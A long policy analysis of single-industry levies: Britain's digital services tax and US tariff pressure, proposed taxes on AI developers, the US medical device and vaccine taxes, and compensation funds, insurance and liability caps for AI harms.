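Amazon, Apple and Google said they would pass the cost of the British tax on to their customers. In September 2020, Amazon raised its UK fees for independent sellers by 2%. On a £20 item with a 15% commission, the fee rose from £3.00 to £3.06. The tax on £3.06 is about 6 pence, so the increase covered almost all of it.

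The higher fee may have hurt independent sellers by more than the extra 6 pence, because they compete with Amazon, which owes the tax on its marketplace commissions but not on goods it sells itself. Some sellers presumably raised their prices, in which case shoppers paid part of the tax.

That November, Google added a 2% surcharge to advertisements shown in the UK. This may not have passed the full tax on to advertisers, because Google sells most of its advertising by auction and advertisers can lower their bids to offset the surcharge. An advertiser willing to pay £1.02 for a click can bid £1.00, and the surcharge brings the total to £1.02. If every advertiser does this, Google collects the same £1.02 as before and bears the tax itself. Amazon's fee increase is better evidence of pass-through because Amazon sets its commissions directly.

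Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of these taxes companies pass on to their customers. The UK government acknowledges that some companies raised their prices to recover part of its tax, but it doesn't estimate how much they recovered. A 2019 study by Taj, a French firm that belongs to Deloitte, predicted that consumers would bear 55% of the French tax, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies only 5%. But a technology lobby paid for that study, which appeared before anyone had paid the tax.

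Online advertising in Britain grew from £23.5 billion in 2021 to more than £35 billion in 2024, despite the digital services tax. The tax evidently didn't cripple the market, although the market might have grown faster without it.

The price increases shifted part of the tax from a few large firms to their many customers. A seller with £100,000 of yearly sales and a 15% commission would pay Amazon an extra £300, which is annoying but far too little to justify a lobbying campaign. Amazon also had less to gain from repeal once it had raised its fees. A levy that firms can pass on may therefore be easier to keep than one they must absorb, even though voters probably like it less if they learn who is paying.

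### Six differences from a general tax

The table compares the British tax with raising the same £944 million a year by increasing income tax or VAT.

| | Digital services tax | General income tax or VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of opponents | 32 groups paid in 2025–26 | Tens of millions of workers and shoppers |
| Stake of each | About £30 million on average, and far more for the largest | About £14 per resident |
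| Visibility to voters | Low, unless a company adds a surcharge | High for income tax on a payslip; lower for VAT, which is part of the shelf price |
| Freedom to move or redefine the activity | Users stay where they are, but a changed business model can take revenue out of scope | Few people emigrate over a small increase, and VAT covers most spending |
| Stability of revenue | Growing, but dependent on a few firms and on trade politics | Much larger and steadier, though it falls in recessions |
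| Who bears the cost | Owners, sellers, advertisers and shoppers, in unknown shares | Mostly workers for income tax and shoppers for VAT |

A firm can send a tax to the government without opposing it. About 2,000 of the UK's largest businesses sent HMRC £337 billion in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026). This was more than 400 times what the digital services tax raised that year, and it included tax they paid on behalf of employees and customers. A supermarket sends the government a lot of VAT but has little reason to lobby against it, because its competitors charge the same VAT on the same goods.

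A very small increase in a general tax would raise as much as the digital services tax. VAT brought in £154.3 billion from April 2025 to January 2026, according to HMRC figures reported by Grahams. At that pace it raises about £185 billion a year, so increasing the 20% rate to about 20.1% would replace the digital services tax's revenue. A shopper would pay about 8 pence more on £100 of taxed goods.

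A government could well find the VAT increase harder to pass, even though it is so small. Every shopper would pay it, newspapers would put the new rate in their headlines, and the opposition would mention it at the next election. Under the usual explanation, the 32 groups should lobby harder than the shoppers, and they do. But voters can vote against a government over a tax without organizing first, which is probably why Britain taxed the technology companies.

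The digital tax is also harder to escape than corporation tax. A company can move its headquarters and profits to Ireland, but a British user who clicks on an advertisement is still in Britain. Disputes over definitions are a bigger risk for HMRC. The National Audit Office warned that "relatively subtle distinctions" in a business model can move revenue into or out of the tax. For example, a marketplace could buy its sellers' goods and resell them, turning its commission into retail profit, which the digital tax doesn't cover. It would have to handle and pay for the stock to save 2% of the commission, which helps to explain why HMRC hasn't seen this kind of avoidance. A much higher rate might make it worthwhile.

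Total revenue has been steady so far, but HMRC's forecasts for individual companies were poor. It expected 20 groups to pay in the first year, but 11 paid nothing and one paid almost five times the forecast amount. The pandemic explains many of these errors, since people stopped booking travel and bought more online. With only five large payers, a bad year for one could noticeably reduce the total. Official forecasters still expect £1.4 billion in 2030–31, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025), but this depends on British ministers keeping the tax.

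### Why the lobbies lost

Google and Amazon have some of the best-resourced lobbies in the world, and digital services taxes fall almost entirely on a few companies. Olson's theory suggests that these companies should have defeated the taxes in London and Paris. They seem to have lost mainly because they had few local voters to help them. Britain's carmakers and steelmakers can remind members of Parliament of the jobs in their constituencies, but most of the American platforms' owners and engineers live elsewhere.

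The taxes were also a response to a popular complaint. The UK government cited growing public dissatisfaction with how little tax digital businesses paid, and a parliamentary committee had questioned Google and Amazon about it. This fits well with Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because the companies were trying to defend an arrangement that voters had already noticed.

Ireland is a useful test of the local-voter explanation because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, which gives Irish politicians employees and tax revenue to protect. The EU is considering a digital tax of its own, and Ireland has promised to oppose the "self-defeating" plan, according to Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026). Its European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, argues that the companies will pass the cost on to businesses and consumers. He may be right, but other governments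 have heard the same argument and still want the tax.

Foreign ownership can't be the whole explanation, though. *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (Amdor, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget also doubled the UK's surcharge on banks' profits from 3% to 6% for 15 months. Many of those banks are British and employ a lot of British voters. But banks are unpopular and British ministers can usually pass their own budget, which may be enough to get a tax on a few firms through even when those firms are domestic.

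### Canada's retreat

The companies had more success in Washington. In January 2021 the US government found that the British tax discriminated against American companies, which gave it legal grounds for tariffs. That October it agreed not to impose them, and Britain agreed to drop the tax once the new international rules took effect. The rules never took effect. The US announced in early 2025 that it was leaving the agreement, according to TaxWatch, so the taxes, which were meant to be temporary, stayed in place and the dispute continued.

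Canada passed a 3% digital services tax in June 2024 and applied it to revenue going back to 2022. The first payments, covering 2022 through 2024, were due on June 30, 2025. After an annual allowance of C$20 million, a company with C$520 million of taxable Canadian revenue in each of those years would have owed 3% of C$500 million per year, or C$45 million in total. Press reports put the total first bill for American companies at about US$2 billion.

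On June 27, three days before the deadline, President Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Canada announced on June 29 that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada gained less than it had hoped by withdrawing the tax, since Trump broke off the talks again in October over a television advertisement against tariffs.

Retaliation changes who has a stake in the tax. A British whisky exporter has no reason to care what Google pays until the US threatens to tax whisky in return. The exporter then has a large stake, local employees and a member of Parliament who will take its calls, all of which Google lacked. For the same reason, French wine and champagne were a well-chosen target in June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on them unless France dropped its digital tax.

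Even a small tariff would be enough for such a threat, too. Britain sells the US roughly £60 billion of goods a year, so a tariff of only 1.6% would collect more than the digital tax does. With a 10% tariff, American importers would owe £6 billion. If British exporters had to cut their prices to absorb a third of this, they would lose £2 billion, twice what the digital tax raises.

Canada was far more exposed to American pressure than Britain, because it sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the US, compared with around a sixth for Britain. Its digital services tax was also new and companies hadn't yet paid anything, so Canada could withdraw it without losing revenue its budget already relied on. Turkey has also given way, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026).

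### Britain, France and the EU in late 2026

Britain kept its digital services tax when it signed a trade deal with the US in May 2025, and again after a formal review that November. Quinn reports in *They're trying to make a quick buck* that in April 2026 Trump said he would "probably put a big tariff on the UK" if it didn't drop the tax. The prime minister's office called the tax "a fair and proportionate approach" and said its position was unchanged, according to Common Dreams' *Despite 'Big Tariff' Threat From Trump, UK Urged to 'Raise, Not Abolish'*. The main measures in the October Budget didn't include a change to the tax.

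France has taxed digital services at 3% since 2019, and Italy and Austria also still had digital services taxes in July 2026. That month Poland was about to publish a draft 3% tax, and Belgium was preparing one. On June 26 Trump had threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, regardless of existing trade deals. The EU promised to "respond swiftly and decisively," according to ARY News' *Trump threatens 100% tariff on EU countries over digital services tax* (2026).

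The claim that tariffs would be "immediate" may have been a bluff. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February 2026, and his administration has been replacing them under Section 301, a trade law that requires an investigation first. The administration opened one set of these investigations, on manufacturing, in March and won't begin hearings on the proposed tariffs until January 25, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* A government that adopts a digital tax would probably have months to negotiate, although the threat could worry its exporters in the meantime.

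The European Commission proposed two EU-wide digital taxes in 2018, but EU tax laws need the consent of every member government and the governments couldn't agree. Eight member countries have some form of digital tax of their own. According to the Armenian news site Mitk, an early draft of the Commission's 2027 work program would have withdrawn both 2018 proposals, but the final version kept one.

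On November 21, 2026, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed a 3% tax on revenue from online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and more than €50 million from digital activities in the EU. The Commission expects the tax to raise €5.9 billion a year, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom, which cites Politico. The money would help fund the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

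Costa's proposal affects more interests than the usual explanation suggests. Eleven industry associations, some of which represent Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning of trade retaliation. But the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, supports the tax and wants the revenue spent on European technology. Several governments also stand to gain, because the tax would limit their contributions to the EU budget. The benefits of this levy are therefore quite concentrated, since finance ministries are few, well informed and always involved in the negotiations.

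European newspapers oppose the plan as written. The European Publishers Council's *MFF and the EU Digital Services Tax Must Not Penalise European Publishers* (2026) objects that the tax could apply to publishers' own advertising revenue, and that platforms could recover their share through fees and surcharges. Platforms passed the British tax on to sellers who were too small to organize, but publishers already have a lobby, and politicians tend to listen to newspaper owners. The council wants an exemption for publishers' own advertising, and Peltzman's model would predict a good chance of success.

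EU leaders were due to discuss the proposal at a summit beginning on December 17. If they approve it, governments will negotiate the details in 2027. The budget needs unanimous approval, so Ireland alone could block the tax, but it would then have to help find €5.9 billion a year elsewhere.

### Taxing American AI from abroad

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a foreign government that taxed them would anger few of its own voters. The record of digital taxes suggests that a levy on AI developers should be easier to pass in France than in the United States, but also more open to attack by the US government once it passes.

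Existing digital services taxes mostly don't cover AI. Britain's tax applies to search engines, social media and marketplaces, so a monthly chatbot subscription is probably outside it, though a chatbot that searches the web or sells advertising would be harder to classify. If people ask a chatbot questions they used to type into Google, some taxed advertising revenue could turn into untaxed subscription revenue. Even if Britain extended the tax to AI subscriptions, an unprofitable developer could choose the option for low-margin businesses and owe nothing, unless the government excluded AI from that option.

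Governments outside the US have proposed several ways of taxing AI, but none had settled on a design by early December 2026:

| Where | Proposal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Extend Costa's 3% tax to AI companies | The Commission is studying it, two officials told Politico |
| Germany | Tax the economic value that AI creates | The digital minister suggested it; the economy minister opposes it |
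| France | Charge large platforms €0.055 per gigabyte sent to French users | Amendment to the 2027 budget bill, approved by 11 votes to 10 |

In Germany, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger hasn't specified a rate for his proposed AI tax or how to measure the value that AI creates, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz is skeptical, according to the Ukrainian financial site Minfin. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, was similarly vague in 2024, when he said that Europe should tax AI but told Bloomberg Government that he wasn't sure how.

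The French charge would have an exact rate, but it would apply to the amount of data a company sends, which has little to do with AI. A 100-gigabyte game update would cost the company that sends it €5.50. A written chatbot answer takes a few kilobytes, so a million answers might come to 5 gigabytes and cost about 28 cents. The charge would fall mainly on video and games. It would be capped at 15% of a company's French revenue or 2% of its worldwide revenue.

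Extending Costa's tax is the most practical of the three ideas. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the roughly $135 billion in annualized revenue that press reports attribute to OpenAI and Anthropic, a 3% tax would raise about $800 million a year from the two companies. Training models abroad would help them avoid a compute levy but not this tax.

A levy on AI developers could still gain local opponents. Many buyers of AI are businesses, including European startups that build their products on American models, and a developer could add a 3% surcharge to their bills as easily as Google added one to British advertisers' bills. The startups' founders, investors and trade groups in Europe could then oppose the levy. Britain might also find itself in Ireland's position, with an interest in protecting the technology companies it hosts, because Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is in London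 and ministers want other developers to expand there.

A general tax avoids most of these difficulties. About 170 countries have a VAT, and many already apply it to digital subscriptions. If a French customer pays €24 a month for a chatbot, €4 of that is VAT at 20%. Costa's tax, if extended to AI, would take 3% of the remaining €20, or 60 cents. VAT raises almost seven times as much from the same sale. Trump has also complained about European VAT, but European sellers charge it too, so it is much harder to call discriminatory. Business customers can normally reclaim VAT, so it doesn't discourage them from using AI.

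VAT revenue goes into general funds, and a health ministry will usually have a stronger claim on it than an AI testing center. A government that wanted dedicated funding for testing could charge a levy much smaller than a digital services tax. Britain's 2% digital services tax raised $1.3 billion in 2025–26. A charge of around 0.13% on the same revenue would pay for Britain's AI Security Institute, which costs about $80–90 million a year. The US might still object, but it would be awkward for Washington to call such a charge an attack on American companies when New York will soon be billing the largest AI developers for the cost of overseeing them.

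## US taxes on medical devices and vaccines

American makers of medical devices had factories and employees in many states, whereas Google and Amazon had few voters in Britain or France to help them fight a digital tax. The device makers fought a 2.3% federal tax until Congress repealed it in 2019. Vaccine makers still pay a federal tax that began in the late 1980s. Each of these federal taxes applied to a single industry, so comparing them helps show when an industry will tolerate a levy.

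### The tax on medical devices

Congress enacted the device tax in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, to help pay for expanding insurance coverage. From January 2013, manufacturers and importers owed 2.3% of a device's sale price, or $230 on a $10,000 hip implant. The tax didn't apply to exports or to products such as eyeglasses that people usually buy in shops.

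*The Medical Device Excise Tax* (Gravelle and Lowry, 2014), a report for Congress, put the tax's projected revenue at about $38 billion over ten years, or $29 billion after allowing for lower receipts from other taxes. An updated version (Congressional Research Service, 2015) lowered these figures to $30.6 billion and $24.4 billion for fiscal 2016 through 2025. The government never received most of this money, because it collected the tax for only three years.

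| Date | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | House vote to repeal the tax | Passed 270–146; died in the Senate |
| March 2013 | Nonbinding Senate vote for repeal | Passed 79–20 |
| June 2015 | House vote to repeal | Passed 280–140; died in the Senate |
| December 2015 | Year-end tax and spending law | Suspended the tax for 2016 and 2017 |
| January 2018 | Stopgap spending law | Suspended it for 2018 and 2019 |
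| July 2018 | House vote to repeal | Passed 283–132; died in the Senate |
| December 2019 | Year-end spending law | Repealed it; House 297–120, Senate 71–23 |

The main trade group, the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed), led the campaign against the tax and warned that it would destroy American jobs. It is hard to judge the campaign's effect from Republican votes, because Republicans opposed the whole health care law. But 46 Democrats, who had a reason to defend the tax, voted for repeal in June 2015, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

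Many of these Democrats came from places that make devices. Minnesota is home to much of the industry, and both its Democratic senators, Amy Klobuchar and Al Franken, signed on to a repeal bill, according to the Star Tribune's *Congressional Research Service refutes device tax claims*. Indiana and Pennsylvania each had a Democratic and a Republican senator who supported repeal. So did both candidates in the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, including Elizabeth Warren, who now proposes to tax data centers' energy use. Since Warren evidently doesn't object to narrow taxes in general, the local industry probably explains her support for repeal.

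The usual explanation fits this case well. Congress didn't replace the revenue from the device tax, so repeal moved a cost of about $2.4 billion a year from one industry to taxpayers in general, or about $15 per income tax return. But the industry needed almost ten years to win, even though clear majorities supported repeal in several votes. Obama opposed it, and it finally passed as a small part of a spending law that Congress had to pass anyway.

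### The job losses that AdvaMed predicted

A 2011 study that AdvaMed commissioned predicted that the tax could eliminate up to 43,000 jobs. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group that opposed repeal, cites a Bloomberg Government analysis that called the study "not credible," partly because it overstated companies' reasons to move production abroad. A company that moved a factory to Mexico would still owe the 2.3% tax on devices it imported into the United States.

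The Congressional Research Service estimated that the tax would reduce output and employment by no more than 0.2%, or at most 800 of the industry's 400,000 jobs. The effect was small because the rate was low, about half of output was exempt, and hospitals buy nearly as many pacemakers when the price rises slightly. Because demand responds so little to price, the Service expected most of the tax to lead to higher prices rather than lower company profits.

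The medical device industry added more than 20,000 jobs in the first year of the tax, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Congress, Consider the Facts not Fiction*, which acknowledges that the industry might have added more without the tax. The predicted collapse didn't happen, though one year of job figures can't confirm the 0.2% estimate.

Opponents cited the same government research. The Joint Economic Committee's *An Economic Analysis of the Medical Device Tax* quoted the research's conclusion that the tax was "challenging to justify" under ordinary tax theory. The device tax served neither of the usual purposes of an excise tax very well: discouraging something harmful, as a tobacco tax does, or funding something its payers use, as a gasoline tax funds roads.

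Britain's digital tax suggested that a levy might be easier to keep if companies can pass it on, so it's odd that medical device companies fought so hard against a tax of supposedly that kind. They may have fought it because passing on a tax takes time and bargaining power, and hospitals often buy under long contracts. A young company with $20 million in sales and no profit would owe $460,000 whether or not it could raise its prices. Executives may also have disagreed with the economists about whether companies could pass on the tax.

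### Why vaccine makers got a tax and a shield

In the late 1970s and 1980s, many parents sued over injuries they blamed on vaccines, especially an older whooping cough vaccine. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) explains that some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices. Genetic Literacy Project's *Congress created a mechanism to address rare vaccine injuries* (2026) adds that the departures created a risk of shortages and the return of deadly diseases.

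Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which President Reagan signed in November 1986. Under the act, people who believe a vaccine injured them must first bring a claim against the government through the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The act protects manufacturers from most lawsuits, and a tax on their vaccines funds the compensation.

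The program could not begin until Congress enacted the tax, which it did in 1987. The original rates reflected how much compensation each vaccine was likely to require: $4.56 for a dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but 29 cents for polio. In 1997 Congress replaced them with a flat 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed at $2.25. Manufacturers pay the tax, but the federal government buys about half of all childhood vaccines at prices that include it, so the government bears some of the cost.

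Each new vaccine gets the protection only if the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, the health secretary adds it to the program, and Congress taxes it. A company that wants the protection therefore has a reason to ask Congress to tax its own product.

### A claim for a shoulder injury

Suppose a woman gets a flu shot and can barely lift her arm the next day. She files a petition against the health secretary in the US Court of Federal Claims and includes her medical records. Staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) review them, and the Justice Department files the government's response. One of eight special masters, court officers who act much like judges, then decides the case.

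The program has a table of injuries and the time within which symptoms of each must start. It gives shoulder injury a 48-hour limit for this vaccine, so the special master presumes the shot was the cause unless the government proves otherwise. For an illness that isn't on the table, the woman would need to show a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

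If she wins, she can recover her medical expenses, her lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The program also pays her lawyer, usually even if the claim fails. If she accepts the award, she gives up the right to sue. She can instead reject it and sue the manufacturer, but she would normally have to prove fault, and the law rules out most claims over unavoidable side effects.

Special masters are supposed to decide vaccine injury claims within 240 days. If they don't, the petitioner can withdraw and sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes the case of a petitioner, Stratton, who filed in 2020 over Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus. She withdrew after the deadline and joined a large lawsuit against Merck. Her lawyer, who had withdrawn about 320 such cases, then asked the program for more than $10,000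 in fees. The chief special master refused because her symptoms had begun before the vaccination and it was clear from the petition that filing it was a formality before suing.

So the protection from lawsuits is incomplete. But going through the program first takes time, and in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that people who miss its filing deadline cannot sue later.

### Payouts, delays and caps

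By August 1, 2026, the program had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). It had paid $5.02 billion to petitioners, or $5.67 billion including legal costs. For petitions filed since 2006, it has compensated about two people for every million vaccine doses distributed. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

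*Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) reports that the fund held $4.7 billion on November 30, 2025. In fiscal 2025, the fund received $131 million from the tax and $169 million in interest, and spent $314 million. At that rate of spending, the balance would last about 15 years even with no new income.

The program has served petitioners less well. A case takes two to three years on average. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) notes that more than 3,400 cases were pending in September 2025 and that the law still limits the program to eight special masters. Congress has never adjusted the $250,000 limit on pain and suffering or the $250,000 payment for a death for inflation. If it had, each would be roughly $700,000 today.

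The compensation fund has a large balance while many claims await a decision, which suggests that the tax isn't the problem. Congress could spend more on deciding claims, but bills to do so haven't passed. Representative Lloyd Doggett, a Texas Democrat, has drafted another, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026). An earlier version would have added special masters, raised the caps on compensation and tied them to inflation.

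A separate program covers Covid vaccines, and Congress funds it through annual appropriations instead of a dedicated tax. KFF reports that by March 2026 this program had decided 6,827 Covid vaccine claims and found 95 eligible, or 1.4%. The tax-funded program has compensated about half of the petitions it has decided. Funding can't explain the whole difference, since the Covid program requires stronger proof, pays no legal fees and has no table of presumed Covid vaccine injuries. But the tax does give the tax-funded program money that Congress doesn't have to find each year.

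The Covid program also gives reason to doubt that manufacturers like paying a levy. Congress created the program in 2005 for emergency medicines and gave their makers broad immunity without taxing them. Companies have no reason to ask for a levy if they can get protection without one.

### Kennedy and the vaccine program

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, promised in July 2025 to "fix" the program. He removed at least four of the nine members of its advisory commission in January 2026, according to The Defender's *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program*, which cites the news site STAT. In October his department announced a research clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

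The administration has also tried to narrow federal vaccine recommendations. A federal court put its new childhood schedule on hold on March 16, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In August the health department asked for comments on its recommendation categories, including the "legal and programmatic consequences" of placing a vaccine in each one (HHS, *Request for Information*, 2026). A new vaccine can't enter the program without a routine recommendation, so changes to the categories could affect which manufacturers get protection.

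The cost of such a program depends heavily on who decides which injuries it covers. Kennedy has argued that it should cover more, including autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group that usually campaigns against taxes, defends the program and cites a study estimating that autism awards could reach nearly $30 billion a year. At that rate, the fund would run out in about two months, and the tax would have to rise from 75 cents to about $170 per disease to cover the awards. The estimate may well be too high, but even a much smaller sum would exhaust the fund.

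### When an industry accepts a levy

The biggest difference between the two taxes is that the vaccine tax came with protection from lawsuits and the device tax did not. Vaccine makers had been facing lawsuits large enough to drive companies out of the market. The health care law gave device makers more insured customers, but many people who need hip implants or pacemakers are over 65 and already had Medicare.

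Device makers could also keep those customers without the tax, because the law's insurance coverage continued after Congress repealed the tax. In Olson's terms, the new customers were a collective good. Protection from vaccine lawsuits works more like a selective incentive, because Congress has to tax a vaccine before the program can cover it.

Companies are probably also more willing to accept a levy if their competitors pay it, but equal treatment isn't enough on its own. A vaccine manufacturer that pays 75 cents per dose doesn't lose sales to an untaxed rival, because imported vaccines carry the same tax. Imported medical devices were taxable too, and the device industry still opposed its tax.

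How the money is used also matters. Vaccine makers pay into a fund that compensates people who might otherwise sue them, so they have a reason to want the fund to stay solvent. The device tax went into general revenue, so device makers had no comparable stake in how it was spent.

The two taxes are hard to compare because they differ in size and partisan history. The vaccine tax raises $131 million a year, roughly a twentieth of what the device tax was supposed to raise, but its rate isn't especially low, since 75 cents on a $25 flu shot is 3%. The device tax was part of a law that Republicans had promised to repeal, whereas a Republican president signed the vaccine act. Two examples make it impossible to tell how much each difference affected political support, though partisanship can't explain why some Democrats voted against the device tax.

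### A compensation fund for AI harms

Several writers have proposed a similar arrangement for AI. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) suggests a state-backed no-fault compensation scheme, modeled on vaccine programs, for harm arising from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under supervision and with temporary exemptions from some laws. People can be harmed even when a company follows every rule, and lawsuits may compensate them slowly or not at all. ARI's report on AI agents, which called liability a stick and immunity a carrot, describes no-fault compensation as a "net."

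A small levy on AI developers could raise as much as the vaccine tax. Press reports put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $135 billion, so a 0.1% levy would raise $135 million a year. Ignoring interest and payouts, it would take about 35 years to build up $4.7 billion, which is less than half the cost of a single $10 billion disaster.

AI harms would also be harder to list. Doctors can define a shoulder injury caused by a vaccine and say how soon it should appear, but nobody can write a comparable table for agents that might hack a hospital, empty a bank account or do something no one has thought of. The harm may also occur abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which draws on vaccine and nuclear compensation, argues that AI supply chains cross borders so often that purely national liability rules will become increasingly inadequate. A fund therefore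 seems best suited to common and fairly small injuries, while the largest ones need insurance or a government guarantee.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry offers a model for liability in large disasters. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for an American reactor accident to the insurance available to the industry. A reactor's owner must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available in total. These contributions are in effect a levy charged only after a disaster, and they give every owner a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors.

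*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes applying much of this to developers of frontier AI models. The developer would be strictly liable for a sufficiently serious accident. Victims could claim only from the developer, not from its customers or suppliers, which would reduce lawsuits and keep premiums down. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance.

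Other proposals would give developers legal protection without requiring payment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers who volunteer for private certification from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Illinois's SB 3444 would have limited lawsuits over disasters if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The RISE Act's safe harbor also requires disclosure.

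### Would protected developers take less care?

The main objection to all these bargains, as an essay in Noema argues, is that companies take more risks when someone else pays for the damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out that ordinary liability rises automatically with the risk. But a cap stops it from rising for the disasters people worry about most.

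Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that had to pay for the whole disaster would buy it. If the law caps liability at $2 billion, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected liability by only $10 million a year, so the developer won't buy it. A flat levy doesn't help, because the developer owes the same amount with or without the safeguard.

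*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* replies that bankruptcy already caps the liability of a developer worth $2 billion at that amount. If the law instead set the cap at $5 billion and required the developer to carry that much insurance, the safeguard would reduce expected claims by $25 million. An insurer that could measure the improvement would lower the premium accordingly, and the developer would buy the safeguard.

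This reply works for small developers but not for Google or Meta, which could pay $10 billion. For them, a $5 billion cap halves the reward for preventing the disaster. They would still buy the $20 million safeguard but would skip one that cost $40 million, even though it would prevent $50 million of harm. A legislature could set a higher cap for richer companies, if they or their insurers could cover it.

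The reply also depends on insurers being able to tell careful developers from careless ones. They have little experience of AI disasters, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that insurers are excluding AI from more policies as losses mount. A law that required insurance nobody would sell would amount to a ban. A government could sell the insurance itself, but officials would have to estimate the same unknown risks and might face pressure to keep premiums low.

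Another reply is to combine limited liability with regulation. The Food and Drug Administration approves vaccines before anyone can sell them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors. Companies in both industries must therefore meet safety standards even though the law limits their liability. American AI developers have no comparable regulator, so copying only the financial arrangements would give them much less reason to be careful. Congress could also charge riskier developers more, as it once taxed riskier vaccines more, or withdraw protection from reckless developers.

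Developers may not want such a deal yet. Vaccine makers accepted a tax after lawsuits had already driven companies out of the vaccine business, and no AI developer is close to that point. Developers of free models could also escape a levy on sales, which would leave the companies that pay it with untaxed competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include events that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, according to the institute's summary. If a large state passed such a law, developers might become much more willing to pay for a limit on their liability.
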